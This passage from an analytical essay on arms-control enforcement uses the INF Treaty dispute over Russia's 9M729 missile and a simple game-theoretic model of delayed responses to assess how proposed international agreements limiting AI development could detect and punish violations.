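The main difference was that Gorbachev wanted something the United States could withhold. According to Arms Control Wonk (2019), he "wanted and needed" a treaty reducing long-range nuclear forces, and by 1988 the radar stood in its way. He also wanted to preserve the ABM Treaty, the main legal obstacle to Reagan's plan for a national missile defence, so the American threat to declare a material breach gave Washington some leverage. The United States could withhold the new treaty or declare a breach without asking an ally to host anything. Russia, by contrast, may not have wanted the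 INF Treaty at all, as Thomas Moore had argued.

The Soviet Union also lost little by giving up the radar, which was unfinished and had been put at Krasnoyarsk for convenience. In the terms used earlier, V was small, and the prospect of losing START made K − G large. The 9M729 was a finished weapon in service with the army, and Russia would have faced almost the same sanctions without it.

Podvig and Woolf emphasise that both sides also agreed on the facts about the radar. Anybody with a map could see that it was in the wrong place, and three members of Congress could visit it. Nobody could check the 9M729's range this way, and the United States kept its proof secret. Podvig and Woolf add that the Obama administration expected Russia to admit a violation before the two sides could discuss remedies.

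The change of leadership also helped. Soviet leaders had approved the site years before Gorbachev took office, so Shevardnadze could blame the military and claim that the new leadership had taken four years to discover the truth. Koch and colleagues find this unbelievable, and Katayev's note supports them, but the claim let the government confess without accusing itself. Putin was already president when Russia began to develop the 9M729, so he had nobody else to blame.

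These causes are hard to separate, but the biological weapons programme helps somewhat. It continued even though Gorbachev was in power, wanted good relations and was negotiating START, so a friendly leader was not enough to end a violation. The weapons were secret and the Soviet military valued them, while the American and British governments raised the subject only in private and did not make START depend on it. The Soviet Union dismantled the radar because it was visible and of little value, and because the United States made a treaty that Gorbachev wanted conditional on its removal.

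The United States had comparable leverage over the 9M729 because Russia wanted to extend New START beyond 2021. Washington could have made an extension conditional on resolving the missile dispute, although this would have been a weaker threat than withholding START, since the United States also valued the treaty and its inspections. The Trump administration showed little interest in an extension on any terms Russia would accept. In early 2021, Joe Biden agreed to the full five-year extension without asking Russia for anything on the 9M729, which no treaty banned by then.

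## Why treaties between great powers rely on the threat to leave

Catching Russia did not give the United States a way to make it scrap the 9M729, and governments that catch another great power cheating are usually in the same position. Roberts (2001) writes in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question* that the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons make the United Nations Security Council the last resort against a persistent violator. But Russia and the United States can each veto the Council's decisions, and neither can attack the other without risking nuclear war. The injured party can still stop complying with the treaty itself, and since the early 1960s scholars have argued about when that prospect is enough to prevent cheating.

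### Iklé's question

In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a memorandum for the American research institute RAND, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection deters a government from cheating only if it also fears consequences that outweigh its gains. The argument became famous through his article *After Detection* (1961) in the magazine *Foreign Affairs*. Most of the debate at the time was about how to detect secret nuclear tests under a proposed ban. Iklé thought this neglected the question of how to respond to violations, because a government that expected to discourage or absorb the response could cheat openly.

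Roberts summarises the reasons Iklé gave for expecting a weak response to a violation. The injured government may have other business with the violator that seems more promising than punishing something already done. Some of its citizens will oppose military measures because they fear war. The violator can gain time by disputing the evidence, which the public must find authoritative and impartial. World opinion will not keep up the pressure, Iklé wrote, because its "memory is so short". A government that wants to avoid a confrontation can therefore doubt the violation, delay its response, or excuse the violation as minor.

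Iklé also distinguished between restoring the military situation that would have existed without the agreement and punishing the violator beyond that. If the injured side only catches up, the violator gains when there is no response and loses nothing when there is one. To deter a government that reasons this way, the other side has to convince it that a violation would bring a larger military build-up than the one the agreement had prevented. Iklé called this a "double sacrifice", because the injured side must be ready to spend more on defence and accept a greater risk of an arms race over an offence that may not endanger it much.

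Critics of arms control think American governments still behave as Iklé feared. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research institute, describes Washington as "loath to call out" violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. It says Washington keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. This fits the Obama administration's handling of the 9M729 better than it fits the American withdrawal in 2019. Koch and colleagues found that the Soviet Union had also expected a response it could tolerate when it built the Krasnoyarsk radar. They recommend that a government decide before signing which violations are likely and what it will do about each. They admit that a government may not want to be seen preparing for cheating, but think the preparations help deter it.

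### Managing violations or punishing them

Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, two American lawyers, argued in the early 1990s that deliberate cheating was too rare to be the main problem. They thought states mostly keep their agreements, and that threats have little to do with it. They blamed most violations on vague wording, a lack of money or skill, or a change in circumstances, and thought other members should respond by talking, clarifying the rule and helping the state that fell short. In their view, sanctions worked mainly against weak countries, and retaliation could do far more harm than the violation it answered. They also thought openness could deter cheating without any punishment, because a state expects to gain less from a violation if it thinks others will notice.

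The INF Treaty's joint commission worked well in the 1990s, and the United States and Russia later settled the RS-24 problem under START without a formal accusation. But in both cases, the two sides wanted the treaty to continue.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accepted that governments generally comply with agreements but doubted that this showed enforcement was unnecessary. They compared governments to a school orchestra that makes few mistakes even after its rehearsals are cut. Rehearsals may be useless, or the orchestra may have switched to easier music. Similarly, governments that cannot enforce difficult agreements may sign only easy ones and then keep them.

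One measure of an agreement's difficulty is its "depth", meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done. By this measure, many famous arms agreements were shallow. SALT II, signed in 1979, cut the number of launchers but let each side increase its land-based missiles with multiple warheads by 40 per cent by 1985. Both countries had already planned much of that growth.

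Countries repeatedly violated the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, a deeper agreement. The treaty allowed the United States to convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but the *Lexington* and *Saratoga* displaced about 36,000. Japan broke the rules more seriously and often in secret. Vague wording explains some of the disputes over fortified islands, but it hardly explains why some ships were much heavier than their governments had announced.

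Downs and colleagues also argued that openness and punishment together produced a success that supporters of the managerial view liked to cite. For more than 20 years, oil tankers largely ignored international limits on dumping oil at sea. Compliance became almost perfect after new rules, agreed in 1978, required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, which inspectors could easily see. Port authorities could also detain a tanker that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day.

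The INF Treaty was an awkward case for Downs and colleagues because it was deep but had no penalty for violations. They doubted it was as deep as it looked, since the Soviet Union, whose plans it had overturned, no longer existed. The later dispute makes their doubt look reasonable. In the 1990s Russia had little money for new missiles, so the treaty constrained it little. By the mid-2000s Russia wanted them, and the treaty had become demanding, with nothing to enforce it.

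### The cost of a late answer

A simple game with invented numbers shows how the threat to leave can enforce a treaty and how delay weakens it. Two countries have agreed not to build a weapon, and each decides every year whether to comply. Each gets R = 3 a year when both comply and P = 1 when there is no treaty and both build. If one cheats while the other complies, the cheater gets T = 5 and the complying country gets S = 0. In a single year, each does better by cheating whatever the other does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

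The calculation changes when governments count future payoffs. Let d be the weight a government puts on next year's payoff compared with this year's. If d is 0.9, a payoff of 1 is worth 0.9 today if it comes next year and 0.81 if it comes the year after. A payoff of 1 every year for ever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 1/(1 − d), or 10. A country that always complies therefore gets R/(1 − d), or 30.

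Now suppose one country cheats, the other takes k years to respond, and the treaty then ends for good. The violator gets T for k years, which is worth T(1 − d^k)/(1 − d) today. From then on it gets P every year. Because those years lie k years ahead, they are worth only d^k × P/(1 − d) today. Compliance pays when

R/(1 − d) ≥ [T(1 − d^k) + P × d^k]/(1 − d).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − d) and collecting the terms with d^k gives R ≥ T − d^k(T − P), which rearranges to

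d^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The top of the fraction is what the violator gains each year by cheating instead of complying. The bottom is how far its payoff falls when the treaty ends. The left side, d^k, is the weight the violator gives today to the year when the response comes, and it shrinks with every year of delay. With the payoffs above, the fraction is 2/4, or 0.5. Since 0.9^6 is about 0.53 and 0.9^7 about 0.48, the violator does better by complying if the response takes six years or less, but not if it takes seven.

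The deadline for responding is shorter if the forbidden weapon is more valuable. With T = 9, the fraction rises to 6/8, or 0.75, and only a response within two years is fast enough. The result also depends heavily on how much the violator cares about the future.

| Weight on next year (d) | Longest delay that still deters, T = 5 | Longest delay that still deters, T = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 years | 1 year |
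| 0.9 | 6 years | 2 years |
| 0.95 | 13 years | 5 years |

The game also clarifies Iklé's complaint about responses that only restore the earlier situation. Ending the treaty punishes the violator by the difference between R and P. If that difference is small, so is the punishment, and "tails we're even" is nearly right. If the injured country goes further and builds so many weapons that the violator's payoff falls to −1 instead of 1, then with T = 5 and d = 0.9, the longest delay that still deters rises from six years to ten.

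The harshest version of this threat is to end the treaty for ever, which game theorists call the "grim strategy". Downs and colleagues calculated how long a punishment must last in a similar game about trade, in which two countries would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent without a treaty. Threatening to suspend the agreement for two periods was enough to protect a 5 per cent tariff cut, but even the threat of ending it permanently could not protect a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The threat to leave can therefore be too weak to protect an agreement that both sides would like.

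### When the threat is believable

The calculation so far assumes that the cheated country will leave. Once it discovers the cheating, it gets S every year if it stays and P every year if it leaves. Here P is 1 and S is 0, so leaving is worth 10 and staying is worth 0.

The threat to leave is credible only if P is greater than S. If the numbers were reversed, with S = 1 and P = 0, the injured country would do better to stay. The violator could foresee this and would expect to get 5 a year for ever, which is worth 50, against 30 for complying. Faster detection would make no difference, because the injured country would still have no reason to leave.

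The Biological Weapons Convention is close to this reversed case. The United States did not want its biological weapons back, so a U.S. threat to leave would not have worried other countries.

The threat to leave also fails if the injured country prefers no treaty to one that everybody obeys (P > R). The threat is believable, because the country will want to leave whatever the other side does, but the violator cannot save the treaty by complying. The threat works only when the injured country prefers a treaty that everybody obeys to no treaty, and no treaty to one that only it obeys.

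A threat to leave permanently is also hard to make credible. Once the treaty has ended, both countries get 1 a year when they could get 3, so they have a reason to forgive and start again. A violator that expects a quick new agreement has less to fear. This is perhaps less serious for an arms treaty than for a tariff agreement, because a new arms treaty takes years to negotiate and is hard to ratify. But those obstacles also make an American government hesitate before leaving.

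### Why inspectors cannot always shorten the delay

Governments often refuse the additional inspections that could reduce delay. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why. In its model, one country may secretly build weapons and the other may monitor it. The monitoring has to reveal enough to make cheating unattractive. But inspectors who can find hidden weapons can also find targets, weaknesses and other secrets, and if they learn too much, their government may prefer to attack or to build weapons of its own. Sometimes no level of inspection is both revealing enough for one country and safe enough for the other, so they reach no agreement.

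Saddam Hussein had a reason to obstruct inspectors even after Iraq had given up its banned weapons. The palaces large enough to hide weapons work were also where he lived, and the office that had concealed the weapons programmes also protected him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials mostly took his obstruction as proof of guilt. In the early 1930s, Britain opposed inspection of land and air forces partly because inspectors would have found that its stocks of war material were dangerously low, and France might then have doubted British promises to defend it. The great powers did agree to limit large warships, which took years to build and were hard to hide, so spies and newspapers could monitor them.

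The INF Treaty depended on this bargain. Between 1980 and 1983 American negotiators asked for inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and the United States eventually realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most secret factories either. After 1985 the negotiators agreed that inspectors would monitor only one production site in each country. At the Soviet plant, inspectors would use a sensor to check whether a departing missile was banned, without learning the details of permitted ones. American officials understood that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations.

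Leaving out the factories that made cruise missiles was therefore one of the concessions needed to get a treaty at all. In 2019 Russia also cited the need to protect its other missile secrets when it refused to destroy the 9M729 under American supervision. This may have been an excuse, but the model shows why a government that was complying might still give the same reason.

Coe and Vaynman also reach a more hopeful conclusion than the game above suggests. If monitoring were perfect and revealed no other secrets, an agreement would be possible even if the injured country needed years to build its response. That country would start building as soon as the other side did, as it would have without a treaty, so the violator would gain no lead by cheating.

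The important delay is therefore the time before the injured country starts to respond, rather than the time it then needs to build weapons. The American delay over the 9M729 was mostly of this kind, since Congress did not order a counterpart until late 2017. But the argument also assumes that a country can respond as fast after decades under a ban as it could have without one. The American record on this is mixed. The United States carried out its first test within weeks of leaving the treaty in 2019, but it did not send a Typhon launcher abroad for nearly five years.

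### The 9M729 in the game

Applying the game to the missile dispute requires a date when Russia began to benefit from cheating. If that was 2008, when American intelligence noticed the first tests, Russia benefited for eleven years before the American withdrawal. With one-year periods, k = 11, T = 5 and d = 0.9, d^k is about 0.31, well below the 0.5 that compliance requires. Cheating is then worth about 37 to the violator, and complying only 30. Complying would be worth at least as much only if T were no more than about 3.9, which would leave little to gain from each year of cheating.

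But a missile on a test range does not threaten anybody, and Russia deployed its first operational missiles only in December 2016. Counted from then, the delay was less than three years. That makes cheating worth about 21, so Russia should have complied. The truth is probably in between, because testing gave Russia no usable force but did give it a head start that it kept after the treaty ended.

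The American threat to leave was so weak in 2014 partly because, in the terms of the game, P was not clearly greater than S. Without a missile to deploy or a country willing to host it, the United States would have gained little in Europe by leaving. Jim Thomas warned the House Armed Services Committee that year against letting Moscow make a "soft exit" while the United States still obeyed the treaty, but the witnesses thought that situation was still bearable.

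By 2018 the Trump administration saw a use for ground-launched intermediate-range missiles against China. This made life without the treaty more attractive to the United States, which made its threat to leave believable. But if the United States had come to prefer no treaty to one that both sides obeyed, its 60-day ultimatum gave Russia no reason to comply, because the United States would have wanted to leave anyway.

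These calculations also assume that the injured country either knows about cheating or does not, so they leave out false alarms. Coe and Vaynman make a similar assumption, since their monitors may miss a violation but never report one that did not happen, though they note that frequent false alarms would make agreements harder to sustain. In the game with d = 0.9, a 5 per cent chance each year that the other side leaves over a violation that never happened lowers the value of complying from 30 to about 24, which makes cheating more attractive by comparison. A quick response to the first 9M729 tests, when the missile could still have been a legal naval one, would have risked this mistake.

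A government also has to convince its allies that its evidence is sound. Roberts recalls that many allies stopped trusting American accusations after the Reagan administration failed to persuade them that the Soviet Union and its partners were using chemical and biological weapons in Asia. He also suspects that some allies find it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to help punish the accused country. The 9M729 threatened the European allies, who had no vote on leaving the treaty. The United States could leave, but it needed their territory to make leaving hurt Russia. So no single government had the payoffs that the game gives to the injured country.

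Domestic politics makes the payoffs even less stable. By Roberts's account, American opponents of arms control had long treated every violation as proof that agreements were foolish, while some supporters ignored violations because they suspected the accusers' motives. A foreign government estimating how long a response will take therefore has to guess who will win the next American election. Russia began developing its missile under George W. Bush and received the notice of withdrawal from Donald Trump, after Barack Obama's eight years in office.

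The most serious difficulty is a violator that wants the treaty to end. Some critics of arms control think this is the normal case. *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg 2025) argues that no meaningful agreement is possible because the United States wants stability while its rivals want to overturn the existing order. The strategist Colin Gray, whom Koch and colleagues quote, called it a paradox that arms control is achievable only by states that don't need it. These claims are too broad, since the Soviet Union was a rival and still destroyed the missiles banned by the INF Treaty. But they may describe Russia's attitude to that treaty after the mid-2000s.

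Suppose Russia preferred no treaty to a treaty it had to obey, so that its P is 4 while R stays at 3. The fraction (T − R)/(T − P) is then 2. Since d^k can never be more than 1, Russia does better by cheating than by complying, even if the United States leaves on the day the cheating starts. On these numbers, Russia also does better by cheating secretly than by withdrawing openly. Withdrawal would have given it 4 a year from the start, while cheating gave it 5 a year until the United States acted and 4 a year afterwards.

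To deter a government with these preferences, the other side would have to make losing the treaty worse for it than obeying it. NATO did this to the Soviet Union by deploying missiles in Europe in 1983. In 2019 NATO said it did not intend to repeat that deployment, so Russia could expect to do well without a treaty.

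## What the missile dispute implies for agreements to limit AI, 2020 to 2026

No treaty limits the development of AI, but researchers have drafted such agreements. Any government that signed one would face Iklé's question about what to do after detecting a violation.

The early work concentrated on detection. In 2020 a report on verifiable claims about AI, led by Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, observed that states rely on reciprocity to keep agreements, with each complying because the other does. Baker's 2023 study of nuclear verification recommended detecting violations quickly and updating the rules as the technology changed. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes case studies of past non-compliance with agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and export controls, and the lessons they drew about enforcement. But *Mechanisms to Verify International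 Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a long survey of ways to catch secret AI projects, does not cover enforcement. The United States detected the 9M729 but failed at enforcement, which much of this work leaves out.

### How the drafts would answer a violation

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. MIRI fears that superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at all mental tasks, would cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards it, possibly for decades. Members would ban training any AI system using more than 10^24 calculations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about four times that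 many. Anybody with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. In 2025 that many chips cost about $500,000.

If one member suspected another of cheating, the accused would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. An Executive Council, at first made up of the United States and China, would take up any complaint still unresolved. If it found a violation, it could require more monitoring, make the violator give up chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions".

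Under Article XII, these measures could include "cyber operations to sabotage AI development, interdiction or seizure of covered chip clusters", and military attacks on AI hardware. They are a last resort, normally taken after sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. But a single state could take them on "credible evidence" that someone was trying to build superintelligence, and the council would review the action afterwards. The other members promise not to retaliate.

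Article XV of the draft agreement lets a member withdraw over "extraordinary events", as the INF Treaty did, but requires 12 months' notice instead of six. The departing state would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and it "remains subject to Protective Actions". Russia's missile became legal when the INF Treaty ended, whereas a country that left under this draft would gain no right to build what the agreement had banned.

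The weak point is that the council must reach consensus before inspecting a suspected site, so the United States could not inspect a Chinese data centre without China's agreement. The INF Treaty's Special Verification Commission had the same defect. If China refused, the United States could impose sanctions, go to the UN Security Council, where China has a veto, or attack. Scher and colleagues' precedents for using force are the sabotage and bombing of Iran and the bombing of Iraq, neither of which had nuclear weapons. They admit that barriers to withdrawal are hard to build, and mention stronger ones, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's chips.

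In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) dismiss a voluntary pause because "Without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged." In their view, the great powers can already deter one another, because each could disable a rival's AI project before it succeeded. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would start with espionage and could move on to covert sabotage of training, open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally missile strikes. The threat of these attacks would also give the state leverage to demand inspections.

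This answers a problem the INF Treaty left unsolved, because the injured state would not have to match the violation or persuade an ally to host anything. It is less clear that a government would carry out the threat. No accuser in the earlier disputes attacked a nuclear-armed state over a violation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also argues that sabotage would slow AI development but is unlikely to halt it permanently. If projects became resistant to cyberattack, only missile strikes would be left, which would be dangerously unstable.

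Other proposals rely on milder measures. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests revoking the licences that chips need in order to run, making chips switch themselves off, and restricting trade. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes chips with built-in devices that could prove how the chips are used. In the simpler version of this proposal, the devices only provide proof. If one state cheated, the others would retaliate, "likely including ceasing to verify and comply themselves". The INF Treaty ended in the same way, and the proposal concedes that this outcome would leave everybody in more danger.

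*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that members could not shut down each other's chips and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Russia's conduct suggests that this would be a weak reason for a great power. Finke recommends only four months' notice of withdrawal, about as long as the fastest construction of a large AI data centre has taken, so that members can stay ahead of an outsider that starts building. MIRI wants 12 months so that others can dismantle the departing state's AI industry. A short notice period helps an honest member that is about to be overtaken, but it also makes it easier for a dishonest member to leave and race.

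Writers on AI agreements use the INF Treaty mostly as a model of inspection. Scher and colleagues cite its ban on interfering with satellites and its "challenge-like inspections". The second description overstates the treaty's reach, because its short-notice inspections covered only sites on an agreed list. They mention its collapse only in a footnote, as an example of a permanent treaty that ended. They write there that Russia stopped observing the treaty in 2025, but Russia ended its later moratorium that year, not its observance of the treaty.

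### The talks between the United States and China

By November 2026 the two governments had not agreed to anything close to these drafts. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May but signed nothing (Stan 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). On 8 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Trump's lead negotiator on AI, ruled out a pause in AI development "because the Chinese won't pause", according to the Center for American Progress (2026), a Washington think tank.

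Xi visited the White House on 24 September and called for keeping AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The main result was an agreement to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the disputes over AI chips and American export controls unresolved. The next day Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

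The promise would be almost impossible to check, even if the two governments wrote it into a treaty. Someone watching a drone strike cannot see whether an officer chose the target or approved a computer's choice in two seconds. The promise also limits only how armed forces use AI, leaving companies free to build more powerful systems.

The two governments are also short of people to negotiate anything stricter. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that no American institution is clearly responsible for evaluating AI models or for talks on reducing their risks, and that China has no clearly empowered evaluator either. The INF negotiators could rely on arms control agencies and years of earlier talks. The Institute for Progress (IFP) in Washington recommends using the new dialogue to prepare verification measures before they are needed. It cites a July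 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination.

### How limits on AI differ from limits on missiles

The INF Treaty banned physical objects, while an agreement on AI would mostly ban an activity, the training of powerful models, which produces a computer file. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this with the way inspectors distinguished the banned SS-20 from the SS-25, a legal missile that looked the same from outside. They used physical measurements that experts on both sides accepted. Researchers have no comparable measurement of whether an AI system is dangerous.

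The drafts therefore limit chips and calculations, which inspectors can count. Some of this is easier than counting missiles, because training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies can make. But a satellite picture of a data centre does not show whether the chips are running a model for customers or training a banned one, just as a picture of a 9M729 on its truck does not show how much fuel the missile holds.

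One proposal tries to solve this by auditing nearly every chip in the world. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out Plan A, a scenario in which an agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence until 2040. Under the plan, according to *Introducing Plan A*, each country would know that at least 98.5 per cent of the other's chips were in sites it could audit. A training run on the hidden 1.5 per cent would take about 67 times as long as one on all of a country's chips, but only about seven times as long as one on a tenth of them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* sets a target of more than 100 times as long.

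AI also has far more legitimate uses than missiles do. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) point out in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that sarin has no civilian use, while the same cluster of chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons. The INF Treaty had a small version of this problem because it made an exception for naval missiles, which was enough to hide the 9M729's purpose for about three years. Data centre inspectors would face the problem at every site.

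The dispute over the missile also moved slowly compared with AI. METR, which tests AI systems, measures progress by the longest tasks that AI can complete at least half the time, judged by how long they take skilled people. It finds that this length doubles within months. The United States took about three years after noticing the first 9M729 tests to tell Congress, and about five to confront Russia. If task length doubled every six months, it would grow 64-fold in three years and about a thousandfold in five. The trend may not last that long, and a secret project with few chips would progress more slowly. But a response that took five years would almost certainly come too late.

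The value of a head start is more uncertain. American commanders thought the 9M729 gave Russia little military advantage, but Hendrycks and colleagues fear that the first country with superintelligence could gain a "strategic monopoly" and dictate terms to everybody else. If so, a violator might need to cheat successfully only once. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), however, presents an economic model of a 36-month pause in which the weaker country can cheat from the first day and overtake the stronger one, but the stronger country still reaches the most advanced AI first after it restarts. Cheating therefore wins in this model only if a temporary lead is decisive in itself, which Gan has to assume.

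A violation may also be impossible to undo. In 1991 inspectors could confirm that a missile was gone because they had watched a crew destroy it. If a government deleted a banned model in front of inspectors, they could not know whether it had kept a copy. They could still take away the chips, but engineers would remember any discovery that reduced the computation needed for training, which would make the violator's next attempt easier to hide. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two thirds each year.

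The INF Treaty was essentially a bargain between two countries. An AI agreement could start that way, since Finke puts the United States about seven months ahead of second-placed China. But Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would last a couple of years before somebody else caught up. China's absence from the INF Treaty was one reason the United States left, and an AI treaty between only the United States and China would have the same weakness.

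MIRI replies that a coalition controlling advanced chips, the factories that make them and cloud computing would not need every country to join. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds that members would have to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" against outsiders. Larger agreements also need different inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that, across 33 treaties, members inspected one another directly under 95 per cent of the checking arrangements in two-country treaties, while treaties with many members used an international body about half the time.

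### The game when a race harms everybody

In the earlier missile game, each country got a payoff of 3 a year when both complied, 1 when the treaty had ended and both were building, 5 for cheating undetected, and 0 for complying while the other cheated. Those numbers suit a weapon that is useful to have and expensive to race over. Many supporters of an AI agreement think a race could kill everybody, so the payoff from racing, P, should be well below zero.

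Suppose P is −5. Cheating then leads to a much worse future, and complying is the better choice as long as d^k is at least (5 − 3)/(5 + 5), or 0.2. With d = 0.9, d^15 is about 0.21 and d^16 about 0.19, so the threat to end the agreement would deter cheating even if the response took 15 periods, compared with six in the missile game.

But the injured country would not carry out its threat to leave, because leaving would give it −5 in every period and staying would give it 0. The cheater can work this out too, so it does better by cheating. Making the race more frightening makes the punishment harsher, but it also removes the reason to believe that the injured country would carry it out.

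The threat becomes believable if falling behind is even worse than racing. The table shows how the result depends on this condition and on the prize for cheating, with R fixed at 3 and d at 0.9.

| Assumption | T (cheat) | P (both race) | S (comply while the other cheats) | Longest delay that still deters | Would the injured country leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile treaty | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 periods | Yes |
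| Race harms both | 5 | −5 | 0 | 15 periods | No |
| Falling behind is worse still | 5 | −5 | −10 | 15 periods | Yes |
| The same, with a large prize for the cheater | 20 | −5 | −10 | 3 periods | Yes |
| Winning is worse than a kept agreement | 2 | −5 | −10 | No limit | Yes |

The last row matches *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which calls a race to superintelligence a trust dilemma. If a government expects to lose control of what it builds, or to provoke a war by building it, cheating would leave it worse off than complying, even if it were never caught. Agreements would then need little enforcement. A government would race only because it believed, perhaps wrongly, that the other was racing, so inspections would matter more than penalties. Bessent's explanation of why America could not pause fits this description, since he spoke of what China would do rather than what America might win. But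 a government that wanted to win could also use that explanation as an excuse.

The five rows are guesses about what governments believe, and officials in the same government may disagree about which is right. NIPP (2026), the American institute that accuses Washington of tolerating violations, says China "intends to cheat" on any AI treaty because China is behind and a treaty would slow only the United States. That view puts China in a row with a large prize. NIPP cites German cheating under the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet cheating in the Cold War as precedents. These show that a government may sign in bad faith, but they are poor evidence of what China thinks about superintelligence.

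Gan's model includes a possibility that the game leaves out, which is that a violator finishes before anybody responds. Two countries pause with the weaker one six months behind, but their stocks of computing power keep doubling every six months. If the weaker country cheats at the start, it catches up in 12 months. If it waits two years, it has so many more chips that catching up takes 5.7 months, although the visible gap has not changed. The other side therefore has less time to respond the longer the pause lasts.

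Monitoring does not have to be perfect in this model. At the start, a 32 per cent chance of catching the cheater within the 12 months is enough, because the cheater would lose a lot if caught. But as the available time shrinks, each country has to pay for more monitoring, and after 18.9 months this costs more than the agreement is worth to either of them. If the injured country also needs two months to restart its own programme, the agreement becomes unsustainable after 10.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months, which is still shorter than Plan A's five-year pause.

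These dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, and he says that he had no evidence to guide some of those choices. The direction of change is more reliable, because a pause that lets chips accumulate makes cheating faster every month. Gan also encounters the problem in the second row of the table. When he replaces his mild payoffs with an 80 per cent risk that a race ends in catastrophe, the leading country would rather wait than restart, so its threat to restart is empty. The threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months, when safety research during the pause has made a race less deadly. Monitoring becomes too expensive at month 10.4, so the agreement can hold for only about four months.

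### Lessons for the design of an AI agreement

Russia could use the exception for naval tests to conceal the 9M729 because the exception depended on what a missile was meant for. An AI agreement would be easier to enforce if it defined violations as actions that inspectors could observe, whatever the reason for them. MIRI's limits on calculations and on the size of unmonitored chip clusters work this way, so nobody would have to establish why a government had 10,000 undeclared chips.

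Limits on computing power can restrict a harmless project, such as a large medical model, and miss a dangerous one that a clever team trains below the limit. Finke notes that AI would keep improving under a cap through better methods and data. This is why Scher and colleagues also want to ban some research, but officials would then have to judge purpose again, by deciding whether a mathematical result "advances" AI. The best available compromise is probably to reserve fast and severe responses for breaches of the countable limits, and to handle research disputes through consultation.

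American secrecy about the 9M729 left allied governments defending an accusation they could not explain. Members of an AI agreement could instead use evidence they had agreed to collect jointly, such as readings from sensors in declared data centres. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a permanent international inspectorate that would monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud services, and would automatically inspect when it detected unusual computing activity. They want inspections to be automatic because governments have historically not asked for special inspections of a country backed by a great power.

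Joint sensors, however, cover only the sites a government has declared, and a cheater would presumably use others. Evidence about a hidden site would still come from spies, intercepted messages or defectors. Automatic triggers would also produce false alarms, which matter more when the response is fast. Monitoring also reveals secrets, which is Coe and Vaynman's explanation of why arms control is rare. It applies strongly to AI, because an inspector who can check what a data centre is computing may also learn how a company trains its models and where to strike. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could inspect the code on site and report only whether it complies. Both governments would then have to trust that system, and neither would want the other to have built it.

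Russia's offer in Geneva to display the 9M729 failed partly because the two governments had never agreed on what would prove a cruise missile's range. They had to devise a test during a crisis, when each suspected the other of designing it to win the argument. AI negotiators could agree on such procedures in advance, such as how inspectors choose which chips to examine, what records of a training run a company must keep, and how a government can show that a suspicious building is a bank's data centre.

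In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman doubts that this would be ready in time. By his account, the AI Futures Project concedes in its own assessment that many of the necessary systems do not exist, and that work on several has not started or is behind. Plan A nevertheless moves from prototypes to checking about 99 per cent of the world's AI computing power in around three years. Friedman adds that the parties would still have to trust the initial declarations, the inspectors, the standards of evidence and whoever settles disputes. A good demonstration can show that the inspected site complies, but not that no other site exists. These are reasons to start the technical work early, and they weaken any plan that depends on finishing it quickly.

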